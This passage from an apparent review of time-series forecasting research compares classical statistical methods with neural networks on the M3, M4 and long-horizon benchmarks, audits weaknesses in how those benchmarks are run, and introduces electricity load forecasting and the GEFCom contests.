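| ETS | 1 | 11.17 | 0.90 | 34 |
| ARIMA and ETS | 2 | 10.97 | 0.88 | 78 |
| Feed-forward | 50 | 11.51 | 0.91 | 1,370 |
| WaveNet | 50 | 11.51 | 0.97 | 8,872 |
| Transformer | 50 | 11.36 | 0.96 | 1,374 |
| DeepAR | 50 | 11.25 | 0.93 | 9,064 |
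| All four kinds of network | 200 | 10.41 | 0.86 | 20,680 |

No single kind of network beat ETS, even as an ensemble of 50 copies. Only the combination of all four kinds beat the classical pair, by 5.1% on sMAPE and 2.3% on MASE. It took about 14 days of computing, 265 times the classical pair's 78 minutes. The search for good settings took another 7,289 hours, or ten months on one machine.

A stronger classical method than ARIMA and ETS was also available. Theta scored 10.89 in the 2018 study on the same series and the same 18 months, which beats both and reduces the networks' lead to 4.4%. ARIMA scored 11.28 in that study, well below its 11.98 here, possibly because the 2018 study first transformed the data to even out their variance.

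The networks did slightly better on the full M3 collection of 3,003 series:

| Forecast | sMAPE |
|---|---|
| Linear regression, one for all series | 16.99 |
| Naive2 | 15.46 |
| ETS | 13.34 |
| Theta | 13.05 |
| ARIMA and ETS | 13.04 |
| EXP, a refinement of Theta | 12.71 |
| DeepAR (50 networks) | 12.71 |
| N-BEATS | 12.37 |
| All four kinds of network (200) | 12.27 |

The 200 networks beat the classical pair by 5.9%, and by a similar margin when the researchers added a second, earlier forecast origin. They beat EXP, the best classical method in the comparison, by 3.5%. DeepAR now beat the pair even without being combined with the other kinds of network.

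The linear regression shows that training one model on all the series is not enough. It did reasonably well on yearly data but was less accurate than Naive2 on quarterly and monthly data. Makridakis and colleagues suggest that a single set of linear weights cannot represent the seasonal patterns of so many different series, but that a network can.

### Short and long horizons

On the 1,045 monthly series, the classical pair was more accurate than the 200 networks for the first three months and less accurate from the fourth month on. The table gives the sMAPE for individual months and includes two of the four kinds of network.

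| Months ahead | ARIMA and ETS | DeepAR | Feed-forward | All 200 networks | Gain of the 200 over the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.91 | 8.05 | 10.35 | 8.55 | −8.1% |
| 2 | 7.83 | 8.12 | 9.37 | 8.00 | −2.2% |
| 3 | 9.28 | 9.76 | 10.41 | 9.41 | −1.4% |
| 4 | 9.96 | 9.78 | 11.30 | 9.76 | 2.0% |
| 6 | 9.45 | 9.78 | 9.86 | 8.87 | 6.1% |
| 12 | 10.73 | 10.91 | 11.91 | 10.06 | 6.2% |
| 15 | 14.01 | 13.73 | 13.62 | 12.68 | 9.5% |
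| 18 | 15.07 | 15.16 | 14.08 | 13.81 | 8.4% |

Makridakis and colleagues suspected that the cause was what each model minimises in training rather than the type of model. ARIMA and ETS programs choose parameters that minimise one-step errors, then extend the forecast to later months. A network trained to forecast all 18 months together trades some accuracy in the first month for better accuracy in the last.

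To test this, they fitted a single classical model, Holt's exponential smoothing with a trend, to the 1,045 series in two ways. One version minimised the one-step error, as usual, and the other minimised the average error over 18 steps. The one-step version was better at short horizons, its advantage faded at medium ones, and the 18-step version was better at long ones. The crossover therefore appeared without any neural network. This makes sense for a model with a trend, because a slope that is wrong by 1 unit a month adds 1 unit of error next month but 18 units 18 months ahead. Fitting to 18 steps penalises a slope that reacts too readily to the latest values.

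Holt's method may exaggerate the effect because it extends its slope in a straight line indefinitely. Theta extends only half the slope. At long horizons (months 13 to 18), the 200 networks beat the classical pair by 8.5% but Theta's 2018 score by only 5.2%.

The explanation fits only some of the individual networks. As expected, the feed-forward network, which outputs all 18 months at once, was 31% worse than the classical pair in the first month and 7% better in the last. DeepAR learns to predict one step at a time and feeds its forecasts back in, much like ARIMA, and it stayed within 2% of the pair in both months. WaveNet also works one step at a time, but it did poorly in the first month (10.06) and well in the last (14.50), so something other than the training objective must have affected it.

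The crossover also disappeared on the full set of 3,003 series, where the 200 networks tied with the classical pair at the first step and were 10.3% better at the eighteenth. Makridakis and colleagues point out that the yearly and quarterly series needed only six or eight steps, so those networks had fewer horizons to balance. They did not test this plausible explanation, for example by training monthly networks on a shorter horizon.

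### N-BEATS on the M4 data

Oreshkin and colleagues built N-BEATS partly to refute the M4 organisers' view that the future lay in hybrids and combinations. They ran it on all 100,000 M4 series after the competition and compared it with the best entry of each type:

| Forecast | sMAPE | OWA |
|---|---|---|
| Best pure machine-learning entry | 12.894 | 0.915 |
| Best purely statistical entry | 11.986 | 0.861 |
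| Runner-up (trees weighting statistical forecasts) | 11.720 | 0.838 |
| Winner (Smyl's hybrid) | 11.374 | 0.821 |
| N-BEATS, both versions combined | 11.135 | 0.795 |

A network without exponential smoothing beat Smyl's winning hybrid by 3% and the best statistical entry by almost 8%. It also had the lowest error on 1,311 tourism series, with an average percentage error of 18.52, against 19.84 for the commercial program ForecastPro and 20.88 for both ETS and Theta. Smyl's hybrid was still clearly better on the large group of monthly series about individual companies and products.

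These strong neural results did not come from depth and global training alone. Oreshkin and colleagues also tested a plain network with the same number of layers but without N-BEATS's backcast subtraction or summed partial forecasts. With 18 networks in each ensemble, the OWA rose from 0.803 to 1.030, making the plain network less accurate than Naive2. Someone who tested only the plain version could have wrongly concluded that deep networks forecast the M4 series poorly.

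N-BEATS combines 180 networks, but it still beats Smyl's entry with only 18. Each network takes 30 minutes to two hours to train on a graphics processor, so training 18 takes 9 to 36 hours in total, compared with 90 to 360 hours for all 180.

As is usual in a re-run, the test values were already public, which gave N-BEATS an advantage over Smyl's entry. Oreshkin and colleagues chose their settings on a separate validation period, which limits but cannot eliminate this advantage.

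### N-HiTS against classical methods

*Forecasting with Deep Learning* (Cerqueira, Roque and Soares, 2024) compares N-HiTS at its default settings with six classical methods on 99,140 yearly, quarterly and monthly series from M3, M4 and the tourism data. Because an average over that many series can hide where a method wins, the paper breaks the results down by horizon, difficulty and unusual values.

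N-HiTS had the lowest average sMAPE, followed by Theta. N-HiTS was about level with Theta and ETS at the first forecast step and ahead of them at the last, which matches the pattern in M3. It beat Theta on only about half of the individual series, so its lower average must come from the size of its errors rather than how often it won. Consistent with this, it had the lowest error when each method was judged on its own worst 5% of series.

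*ModelRadar* (Cerqueira, Roque and Soares, 2025) ran a larger test of 24 methods, including LightGBM and XGBoost, on 75,797 monthly and quarterly series. It tuned each network and tree model with 20 random trials and forecast one year ahead. N-HiTS came first again, but ETS came second, ahead of eleven other kinds of neural network. ETS and Theta were the most accurate at the first step and N-HiTS at the last. When any difference in sMAPE below 10% counted as a tie, N-HiTS and ETS tied on a large share of the series.

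LightGBM's boosted trees ranked poorly on average, although only N-HiTS did better when each model was judged on the 10% of series it forecast worst. As in M4, the trees had no covariates.

The two studies' results differ on difficult series, which both define as those where the seasonal naive forecast did worst. In the 2024 study, N-HiTS still led on the worst 5% of series, but by a smaller margin than usual. In the 2025 study, simple exponential smoothing had the lowest average error on the worst 10%, followed by ETS and Theta. The series selection, horizons and settings all changed between the studies, so the cause of the difference is unclear.

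Classical methods also did better on anomalies, meaning values outside the seasonal naive method's 99% prediction interval. ETS beat N-HiTS on these values in both studies. This is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems, because the researchers could identify the anomalies only from the outcomes. If monthly sales normally vary between 80 and 120, a method that always predicts 120 will do badly overall but well in the months that reach 150. A fairer test would measure how well each method forecasts after an anomaly appears in its input, because that information is available when the forecast is made.

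### Re-runs from 2026

The gap at long horizons can be much larger on other kinds of data. *Deep Learning vs. Statistical Models for Multi-Horizon Price Forecasting of Second-Hand Electronics* (Buczyński, Woźniak and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on the prices of more than 100 used phones and laptops on Polish websites. From one to seven days ahead, all eleven had an average percentage error of about 0.72%, and the naive forecast was competitive. At 365 days, N-BEATS had an error of 8.51%, against 14.94% for the best statistical model. The researchers had expected the networks' advantage to shrink as the horizon grew, and it did for the recurrent and convolutional networks, which became much less accurate beyond 90 days.

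Smoothing the data explains some of the tie at short horizons. Each value in the series is the average price over the last 30 days, so consecutive values share 29 of their 30 days and the series hardly changes from one day to the next. The year-ahead result rests on only 39 months of data, so all the year-ahead forecasts fall within about two years, when the prices of similar phones may well have fallen together.

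Some neural methods don't need days of computing. An echo state network, for example, is a recurrent network whose internal weights stay at random values, so training only fits the output weights. In *Echo State Networks for Time Series Forecasting* (2026), one such network took 0.14 seconds per series, about as long as ARIMA. On 1,200 quarterly series, its OWA was 0.910, which was better than ARIMA's 0.917 but worse than ETS's 0.900.

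### Ensemble size and tuning effort

Comparing 200 networks with two classical models tests the effect of averaging as well as the models themselves. Makridakis and colleagues partly addressed this by combining their four kinds of network in pairs. On the 3,003 series, all six pairs beat the ARIMA and ETS pair, by 0.4% to 6.1%, so the networks' lead did not depend on having four kinds instead of two. The best pair, DeepAR with the feed-forward network, was slightly more accurate than all four kinds together. But each pair still contained 100 networks. On the 1,045 monthly series, about 75 networks gave nearly the same accuracy as 200, with roughly a third of the computation.

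The researchers could have added models to the classical side too, with far less computation. They mention that a median of four simple statistical methods came sixth in M4, close behind the runner-up. Ensembles can also mix families. *Multi-layer Stack Ensembles for Time Series Forecasting* (2025) tested 33 ways of combining eleven forecasters, including ETS, Theta, boosted trees and DeepAR, and the combinations outperformed the individual models. A fair comparison would therefore test single models against each other, as *ModelRadar* does, or test the best ensemble from each family that is practical to run.

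Tuning is harder to equalise. A network has many more settings than ETS, so giving every model 20 trials may leave the network far from its best. Limits can hurt classical models as well. *ModelRadar* restricted ARIMA's automatic search to 20 steps to save time. ARIMA then had the highest error of the ten methods examined closely and ranked below even the seasonal naive forecast, but this is weak evidence of how it performs with its normal search.

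The choice of software can matter more than the choice of model. Four methods in the 2018 study differed by more than a point of sMAPE from an earlier run by Ahmed and colleagues on the same 1,045 series. By comparison, the classical pair and the 200 networks were only 0.56 points apart. The largest difference between the two runs was for radial basis function networks, which scored 15.79 in the earlier run and 9.57 in the later one.

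Re-runs are most convincing when researchers change only one part of one model, as they did with Holt's training objective and the connections inside N-BEATS. Rankings of whole model families also depend on who set up each model and how long they spent on it. The best networks have kept their lead at long horizons across several changes of team, software and data, but the differences at the first few steps are small enough that better tuning of the losing model could reverse them.

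## Audits of the benchmarks used to test neural architectures

Since about 2021, most papers that introduce a neural forecasting architecture have ranked models on nine public datasets, with horizons of up to 720 steps, rather than on competition data. The newest model usually comes first. When other researchers have repeated these tests with simple models added, or with every model tuned equally, much of the reported progress has shrunk or disappeared.

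### The nine long-horizon datasets

Four of the datasets are called ETT, for electricity transformer temperature. These transformers are pieces of power-grid equipment, not neural networks. Zeng and colleagues give the size and contents of all nine:

| Dataset | Contents | Series | Time steps | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1, ETTh2 | Oil temperature and load of a transformer, 2016–2018 | 7 each | 17,420 | 1 hour |
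| ETTm1, ETTm2 | The same | 7 each | 69,680 | 15 minutes |
| Electricity | Consumption of 321 customers, 2012–2014 | 321 | 26,304 | 1 hour |
| Traffic | Road occupancy on San Francisco freeways, 2015–2016 | 862 | 17,544 | 1 hour |
| Weather | 21 measurements in Germany, 2020 | 21 | 52,696 | 10 minutes |
| Exchange | Exchange rates of eight countries, from 1990 | 8 | 7,588 | 1 day |
| ILI | US patients with influenza-like illness, from 2002 | 7 | 966 | 1 week |

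The collection is less varied than it looks. Saqur, Bergmeir and colleagues (2026) report in *Seeking SOTA* ("state of the art") that the four ETT sets come from just two Chinese counties, with hourly and 15-minute versions of each recording. A model that happens to suit those two recordings can win four of the nine comparisons.

*Are We Winning the Wrong Game?* (2026) traces the usual test procedure to Informer, a transformer from 2021. A model receives a window of past values and forecasts the next 96, 192, 336 or 720 steps (24 to 60 for the weekly flu data). Researchers first standardise each series with the mean and standard deviation of its training period. With a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, a forecast of 62 for an actual value of 57 has an error of 0.5 and a squared error of 0.25. The published scores are the mean squared error (MSE) and mean absolute error (MAE) over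 all series, steps and windows. *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?* (2024) reports an MSE of 0.753 for a forecast of the mean on ETTh1 at 96 hours, compared with 0.375 for the linear model DLinear.

The test windows move forward one step at a time, so they overlap heavily. ETTh1's test period lasts four months, or 2,880 hours, starting in late October 2017. That period contains 2,161 windows of 720 hours, but only four that do not overlap, all from the same autumn and winter.

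The software scores test windows in batches. If it discards an incomplete last batch, models run with different batch sizes are tested on different sets of windows. With 2,161 windows, a batch size of 32 drops 17 windows and a batch size of 512 drops 113. If the windows are in date order, the dropped ones are always the latest.

### The original claims for N-HiTS

Challu and colleagues tested N-HiTS on six of the nine datasets, leaving out three of the ETT sets. They reported that, on average, its squared error was 16% lower and its absolute error 14% lower than those of the best competing model. They also reported that it trained 45 times as fast as Autoformer, a transformer from 2021.

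Part of this lead came from N-BEATS, the older network that N-HiTS extends. N-BEATS already beat FEDformer, the strongest transformer in the comparison, at every horizon on traffic and weather. The pooling and interpolation that N-HiTS adds helped mainly at long horizons, as intended. When Challu and colleagues removed them, the average MSE over five datasets hardly changed at 96 steps (from 0.195 to 0.196) but rose from 0.484 to 0.548 at 720 steps.

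The only classical model in the comparison was an automatic ARIMA. On the weather data it matched or beat FEDformer at three of the four horizons, but on electricity at 96 hours its MSE was 1.220, against 0.183 for FEDformer. The error was probably so high because the ARIMA had no term for the daily cycle. Linearity cannot explain it, because DLinear is also linear and later scored 0.140 on the same data. The comparison also lacked a naive forecast, which turned out to matter for exchange rates.

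### Boosted trees on flattened windows

A year earlier, Elsayed and colleagues compared XGBoost with eight models presented at leading conferences from 2016 to 2020. Their nine datasets overlap with the later collection only in electricity, traffic and exchange rates. Each input row for XGBoost was a flattened window of past values, covering 24 hours for hourly data. The table gives the mean absolute error on four datasets, with and without simple calendar inputs taken from the timestamp.

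| Dataset | Inputs | Best rival | Rival's error | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Past values | TRMF | 53.3 | 55.5 |
| Electricity | Past values and calendar | DeepGlo | 53.0 | 50.2 |
| Traffic, hourly | Past values | DARNN | 0.007 | 0.030 |
| Traffic, hourly | Past values and calendar | DeepGlo | 0.013 | 0.006 |
| Traffic, 5-minute | Past values | TRMF | 3.33 | 3.00 |
| Traffic, 5-minute | Past values and calendar | DeepGlo | 3.53 | 2.81 |
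| Exchange rates | Past values | TRMF | 0.011 | 0.010 |

DARNN is a recurrent network with attention, and DeepGlo combines a convolutional network with matrix factorisation, which describes many series as mixtures of a few shared ones. On three of the four datasets, the trees' closest rival without calendar inputs was TRMF, which uses matrix factorisation alone, can represent only linear relationships, and is not a deep network.

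On hourly traffic data, adding calendar features cut the trees' error by 80%. A 24-hour input window contains no value from the same weekday a week earlier, so without these features the trees could not predict that a Monday rush hour would follow a Sunday. With them, the trees were only slightly more accurate than DARNN, which had no calendar features.

One network, the Temporal Fusion Transformer, clearly beat the trees on larger versions of the electricity and traffic data. Its absolute errors added up to 5.5% of total consumption and 9.5% of total traffic, against 6.7% and 14.8% for the trees. The trees beat DeepAR on both datasets, by a small margin on electricity (7.0% for DeepAR) and a larger one on traffic (17.0%).

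Elsayed and colleagues set out to correct weak baselines, but some of their own neural baselines were weak. When they re-ran LSTNet, a network with convolutional and recurrent layers, its errors on electricity added up to 99.7% of total consumption. A forecast of zero for every hour would score 100%, so this network had evidently failed to train. They also compared the trees with LSTNet's published scores, where the gap on solar power was only 2%. The electricity and hourly traffic results come from a single test week. On share prices, the trees' absolute error was 70% lower than DARNN's published figure, but their percentage error was six times as high, which suggests that the two sets of scores used different units.

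The study still shows that a carefully prepared tree model could compete with many published networks, and that the papers proposing those networks had rarely included one.

### DLinear against the transformers

Zeng and colleagues suspected that transformers had looked good on long horizons because the models they were compared with forecast recursively and accumulated errors, while most of the transformers forecast all the steps at once. They built three linear models that also forecast all the steps at once. The simplest applies a matrix of weights to the input window. NLinear subtracts the window's last value, applies the matrix and adds the value back. DLinear forecasts the trend separately from the rest of the series.

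The table gives the MSE at the shortest and longest horizons. The N-HiTS scores come from Challu and colleagues.

| Dataset and horizon | Repeat last value | Informer | FEDformer | DLinear | N-HiTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, 96 | 1.588 | 0.274 | 0.193 | 0.140 | 0.147 |
| Electricity, 720 | 1.647 | 0.373 | 0.246 | 0.203 | 0.243 |
| Traffic, 96 | 2.723 | 0.719 | 0.587 | 0.410 | 0.402 |
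| Traffic, 720 | 2.811 | 0.864 | 0.626 | 0.466 | 0.539 |
| Weather, 96 | 0.259 | 0.300 | 0.217 | 0.176 | 0.158 |
| Weather, 720 | 0.465 | 1.059 | 0.403 | 0.323 | 0.351 |
| Exchange, 96 | 0.081 | 0.847 | 0.148 | 0.081 | 0.092 |
| Exchange, 720 | 0.823 | 2.478 | 1.195 | 0.643 | 0.798 |
| ETTm2, 96 | 0.266 | 0.365 | 0.203 | 0.167 | 0.176 |
| ETTm2, 720 | 0.521 | 3.379 | 0.421 | 0.397 | 0.401 |
| ILI, 24 | 6.587 | 5.764 | 3.228 | 2.215 | 1.862 |
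| ILI, 60 | 5.893 | 5.264 | 2.857 | 2.368 | 2.137 |

DLinear had a lower MSE than all five transformers in 35 of the 36 combinations of nine datasets and four horizons. (This ignores one Pyraformer score on the flu data, which must be a misprint because an MSE cannot be below the square of the corresponding MAE.) The exception is ETTh2 at 720 hours, where DLinear scored 0.605 and FEDformer 0.463. Zeng and colleagues report typical improvements of 20 to 50%, but for each comparison they use the best of their three linear models, which nobody could identify before seeing the test scores.

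The linear models' margin also depends partly on which version of FEDformer they are compared with. FEDformer has two variants, and its MSE on the flu data at 24 weeks is 3.228 in Zeng and colleagues' table but 2.203 in Challu and colleagues'. The best linear model scored 1.683, 48% below the first figure and 24% below the second.

Informer, which won a best-paper award, did worse at every horizon than a forecast that repeats the last value on four datasets (weather, exchange rates, ETTh2 and ETTm2). Adding a row for that forecast to the original results table would have revealed this. On exchange rates, repeating the last value beat every transformer, with 31 to 45% less squared error than FEDformer. It also beat N-HiTS at the two shorter horizons.

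In the published scores for the six datasets they share, DLinear has a lower MSE than N-HiTS in 17 of 24 comparisons. N-HiTS has the lower MAE in 13 and DLinear in 10, with one tie. Challu and colleagues trained N-HiTS to minimise absolute error, so which model wins more comparisons depends on whether they are scored by MSE or MAE.

### Unequal input length

Zeng and colleagues gave the linear models 336 past values and the transformers 96. For hourly data, 96 values cover four days and 336 cover two weeks, so only the linear models could use the value from the same hour a week earlier. Zeng and colleagues defended the choice by testing input windows of 24 to 720 values. As the window grew, the transformers' errors stayed level or rose while the linear models' errors fell sharply, so each kind of model had a length that suited it.

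Input length nevertheless determines which model wins some comparisons. In another of their experiments, the plain linear model also received only 96 values. It scored between 0.400 and 0.515 on ETTh1, and FEDformer's published scores were 2 to 6% better at all four horizons. The linear model still won easily on exchange rates.

Later papers tilted the comparison against linear models. *There are no Champions in Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (Brigato, Morand and colleagues, 2025) points out that the TimesNet paper gave every model 96 input values for fairness, although Zeng and colleagues had warned that linear models underfit on short windows. DLinear's mean squared error on the weather dataset rose from 0.176 to 0.196 for forecasts 96 steps ahead. Weather readings come every ten minutes, so 96 of them cover 16 hours, less than one daily cycle.

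Giving every model the same window of past values is therefore no fairer than giving them different windows. Abdelmalak, Madhusudhanan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Channel Dependence, Limited Lookback Windows, and the Simplicity of Datasets* that researchers should tune the window separately for each model. Window length also affects comparisons between neural networks. In one of their examples, the transformer Crossformer clearly beats the network TimeMixer with 96 past values but falls behind it with 336.

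### The neural reply

PatchTST, a transformer that reads patches of neighbouring values, appeared a few months after DLinear and, according to Brigato and colleagues, had the lowest MSE in 87.5% of the comparisons in its own paper. The papers on its successors made similar claims. TimeMixer, which combines the series at several time scales, won 93.8% of its comparisons when every model had the same settings and 81.2% when each was tuned. TimeXer, which applies attention both to patches and across series, won 85.7%. iTransformer, which applies attention only across series, won 33.3%, or 71.4% after its developers averaged the results for the four ETT datasets into one.

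Because these models cannot all be the best, Brigato and colleagues tuned five of them on 14 datasets, using 40 trials per search and input lengths from 96 to 512. They then trained each final model from three random starts. The table shows the average MSE over the four horizons for the seven of these datasets that are among the usual nine.

| Dataset | DLinear | PatchTST | iTransformer | TimeXer |
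|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.474 | 0.414 | 0.424 | 0.425 |
| ETTh2 | 0.485 | 0.379 | 0.378 | 0.377 |
| ETTm1 | 0.403 | 0.394 | 0.408 | 0.412 |
| ETTm2 | 0.151 | 0.156 | 0.166 | 0.168 |
| Electricity | 0.162 | 0.164 | 0.166 | 0.170 |
| Weather | 0.244 | 0.225 | 0.239 | 0.224 |
| Exchange | 0.775 | 0.738 | 0.700 | 0.697 |
| Average rank, all 14 datasets | 3.21 | 2.93 | 2.93 | 2.93 |

PatchTST beat DLinear on five of the seven datasets, by 2 to 22%, and lost slightly on ETTm2 and electricity. This is a counterexample to Zeng and colleagues' finding that transformers lost in almost every comparison. But the models that came after PatchTST did not consistently improve on it. The five models' average ranks are all close to 3, the average rank each would have if they were equally good.

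TimeMixer, the fifth model, had an average rank of 3.00. Its training failed to converge on exchange rates, where its average MSE was 33,705. Its printed scores for electricity and ETTm2 are identical to four decimal places, which looks like a copying error.

### Differences smaller than tuning noise

Tuning changes the scores by as much as a new architecture does. Brigato and colleagues cut DLinear's MSE on the weather dataset at 96 steps by 15%, from 0.198 to 0.168, just by tuning it. PatchTST's lead over the tuned DLinear on the same dataset is 8%, averaged over all horizons. Researchers who tune their own model but copy DLinear's default score could therefore report a large improvement that comes only from tuning.

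Tuning can also reverse a ranking. Brigato and colleagues summarise results from the benchmark library TSLib. When all models shared the same settings, iTransformer had the lowest average MSE (0.342), followed by N-BEATS (0.371) and PatchTST (0.373). After a search for the best settings for each model, PatchTST had the lowest (0.305), followed by N-BEATS (0.313) and iTransformer (0.317). Papers on the newer models generally leave out N-BEATS, which was published in 2019, although it came second both times.

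The choice of datasets and horizons also affects how the models compare. Over all 14 datasets, iTransformer's average MSE was 0.57, compared with 0.71 for TimeXer and 0.80 for DLinear. Nearly all of iTransformer's lead came from one health dataset, MotorImagery. Without it, the four models that trained reliably average between 0.48 and 0.51. Brigato and colleagues also left out one horizon at a time on the ETT, weather and exchange-rate datasets. TimeXer did best without the 96- or 192-step horizon, DLinear without the 336-step horizon and iTransformer without the 720-step horizon.

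Brigato and colleagues built a model, iPatch, to see how easily a new "champion" could arise. It combines ideas from iTransformer and PatchTST, and it got the best average rank of the six models. A Friedman test, which checks whether ranks differ more than chance would explain, gave a p-value of 0.95. If all six models were equally good, differences at least this large would appear 95% of the time. With 14 datasets the test could miss a modest advantage, but the result doesn't support a claim that any model is best overall. iPatch did beat iTransformer on 11 of the 14 datasets, which Brigato and colleagues count as significant. But they compared 15 pairs of models, and one such result among 15 could easily be luck.

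A larger version of the study, *There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2026), covers eight models and about 5,000 trained networks and reaches the same conclusion.

### Are the datasets too regular?

Saqur and colleagues argue that the datasets themselves favour simple models, because most of them repeat the same daily or weekly pattern throughout. They put plain autoregression, in which each value is a weighted sum of earlier ones, beside two dozen neural models on the ETT data. These are the average MSEs over the four horizons for some of them:

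| Model | ETTh1 | ETTh2 | ETTm1 | ETTm2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoformer (2021) | 0.496 | 0.450 | 0.588 | 0.327 |
| DLinear, original scores | 0.423 | 0.431 | 0.357 | 0.267 |
| iTransformer (2024) | 0.454 | 0.383 | 0.410 | 0.288 |
| TimeMixer++ (2025) | 0.419 | 0.339 | 0.369 | 0.269 |
| Tiny Time Mixers (2024), pretrained | 0.403 | 0.332 | 0.340 | 0.252 |
| Autoregression, automatic settings | 0.395 | 0.339 | 0.357 | 0.255 |

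Autoregression matched or beat TimeMixer++, a network from 2025, on all four datasets. Some models pretrained on other data beat autoregression, including Tiny Time Mixers, which did so on three of the four datasets by 1 to 5%. SparseTSF, which is not pretrained, has a published average error of 0.300 on ETTh2, well below autoregression's, but it averaged 0.345 when Saqur and colleagues re-ran it. Because autoregression normally forecasts recursively, its scores are also evidence against Zeng and colleagues' suspicion that recursion had made the older baselines less accurate.

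Most of the table's rows come from other papers, whose settings differ, a practice that Saqur and colleagues criticise. For example, DLinear's MSE on ETTh2 at 720 hours is 0.605 in its original paper, 0.743 in Saqur and colleagues' re-run and 0.839 in a third source. As a rough check, the best scores from Brigato and colleagues' tuned models are 0.414 on ETTh1, 0.374 on ETTh2 and 0.394 on ETTm1, all still 5 to 10% worse than autoregression. The two papers' scores on ETTm2 are too far apart to compare.

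As evidence of regularity, Saqur and colleagues use autocorrelation plots, which show how closely a series resembles itself shifted by a given number of steps. They find peaks at one day in the ETT data, in both the training and test periods. The pattern is less uniform in their plots than in their text, since only three of the seven ETTh1 training series peak at exactly 24 hours. In the weather data, temperature and humidity peak close to one day (144 ten-minute steps), but wind speed has no stable cycle.

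Zeng and colleagues had FEDformer forecast the same 720 hours from two different inputs, the latest 96 hours and the 96 hours before those. With the older input, its MSE rose by only 6% on electricity and 2% on traffic. FEDformer therefore relied mostly on patterns that change little from week to week.

Two other benchmark studies, TFB and BasicTS+, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. Brigato and colleagues report that both recommend transformers for data with clear, stable patterns and linear models for data with trends or sudden shifts. BasicTS+ based this advice on a comparison that left out PatchTST. When Brigato and colleagues compared PatchTST with DLinear at 96 steps on one dataset of each kind, PatchTST did better on both. The two views are compatible if transformers do improve on linear models for regular data, but linear models already capture most of the pattern.

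Saqur and colleagues want researchers to add series with structural breaks and changing volatility, and to include classical baselines in every paper. They also object that papers claim to forecast the weather 30 days ahead, further than specialised weather models can. This objection is mistaken because it treats the weather data as hourly readings from the United States. The benchmark's readings come from one German station every ten minutes, so a 720-step forecast covers five days.

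### Faults of the benchmark and faults of the models

Exchange rates show almost nothing about the quality of an architecture, because the series is so close to a random walk that a model's score mostly reflects how far its forecasts stray from the last value. DLinear beats the transformers by a wide margin on this data but only ties with the naive forecast at 96 and 336 days. It beats the naive forecast at 720 days, but the test period, a fifth of 7,588 days, holds only two separate windows of that length, so the better score could come from a single trend that happened to favor it.

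On the other datasets, the models themselves cause some of the failures. Zeng and colleagues simplified Informer in steps, keeping the data and the 96-step input fixed. For forecasts 96 hours ahead on ETTh1, the full model's MSE was 0.865. Replacing attention with linear layers reduced it to 0.613, removing most of the other parts reduced it to 0.454, and a single linear layer scored 0.400. A weakness of the benchmark cannot explain why the model improved as they removed its parts, though those parts might have helped on a benchmark with more complicated patterns.

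*Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* randomly shuffled the past values given to each model. On ETTh1, this raised the average error of the linear model by 81% and of FEDformer by 73%, but of Informer by only 2%, so Informer was making almost no use of the order of the values. A lack of training data does not seem to explain the transformers' poor results, since cutting the training period on the traffic dataset from about 17 months to 12 lowered the errors of FEDformer and Autoformer in most cases.

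These are faults of particular designs, not of attention in general. PatchTST also uses attention, reads windows of 336 values, and beats DLinear on most of the same datasets. It differs from Informer in several ways, including its patches, its rescaling of each window and its separate treatment of each series, so its success does not show which change mattered. The position paper *Current Benchmarking Hinders Real Progress in Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting* makes this objection more generally, arguing that researchers compare whole architectures and treat such differences as implementation details, although they can account for the results. Some designers of neural models now agree that architecture has had too much emphasis. *ReNF* keeps the network simple and seeks its gains by generating and combining several forecasts, which forecasters have done with classical models since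 the first M competition.

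## Electricity and weather forecasting

The electricity and weather datasets in the research benchmarks contain little besides past values. A power company forecasting tomorrow's demand also has a weather forecast and a calendar, and much of the skill in demand forecasting is in using them. Regression and boosted trees won the main energy forecasting competitions. Neural networks do better on electricity prices, and since about 2023 they have rivalled physical models at forecasting global weather.

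### What drives demand and prices

Electricity is expensive to store, so supply has to match demand continuously. Demand depends heavily on temperature. *A gradient boosting approach to the Kaggle load forecasting competition* (Ben Taieb and Hyndman, 2014) found that, in data from one American utility, heating drove demand below 15°C and air conditioning drove it above 20°C. A straight line cannot describe that U shape, so forecasters use curves, or trees, which split the temperature into ranges. Buildings hold heat, so a model needs the temperatures of the last few days as well as the current one. Demand also falls at weekends and on holidays.

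In a day-ahead market, an auction held today sets a price for each hour of tomorrow. The price is roughly the running cost of the most expensive power plant needed to meet demand. If that is a gas plant, the price follows the cost of gas. Strong wind and sun reduce the need for expensive plants and can drive the price below zero, while maintenance at several plants at once can cause a spike.

A model whose only input is past electricity demand will treat a public holiday that falls on a Monday as an ordinary Monday. Adding a column that marks holidays fixes this. Temperature is harder to include because tomorrow's temperature is known only as a forecast, so a realistic test has to use the weather forecast that was available at the time, including its errors.

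### The GEFCom contests

The Global Energy Forecasting Competition (GEFCom) ran in 2012, 2014 and 2017. One track in 2012 covered electricity demand, or load. Teams received four and a half years of hourly load for 20 zones of a US utility, plus readings from 11 weather stations at undisclosed locations. They had to fill in eight missing weeks and forecast the week after the data ended. For the missing weeks, they had the actual temperatures and the load before and after. Most of the contest therefore tested how well a model estimates load from known weather, which is easier than forecasting.

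Ben Taieb and Hyndman came fifth of 105 teams with an additive model, which adds up separate effects. For hour $p$ of day $t$,

$$y_{t,p} = c_p(t) + f_p(\text{past load}) + g_p(\text{temperatures}) + \varepsilon_t$$

where $c_p$ is the effect of the calendar. They fitted it by boosting, but each round adds a smooth curve in one input instead of a tree. They needed 3,672 models, one for each combination of hour, target week and modelled zone, and each model had about 1,000 observations and 43 possible inputs.

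The organiser, Hong (2013), lists Colin Singleton and Nathaniel Charlton as the winners. They regressed load on temperature and date, and refined the model step by step, for example by treating public holidays separately. Lloyd won second prize by combining boosting with Gaussian processes, which predict from the similarity between inputs. *GEFCom2012 hierarchical load forecasting* (Lloyd, 2014) describes the methods as generic, with few adjustments for electricity. General-purpose machine learning could thus come close to a carefully built regression.

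The 2014 contest had separate tracks for load, price, wind power and solar power. Hong, Pinson and colleagues (2016), in *Probabilistic energy forecasting*, count 581 participants from 61 countries. Teams submitted 99 quantiles for every hour, and the organisers averaged the quantile loss over all of them.

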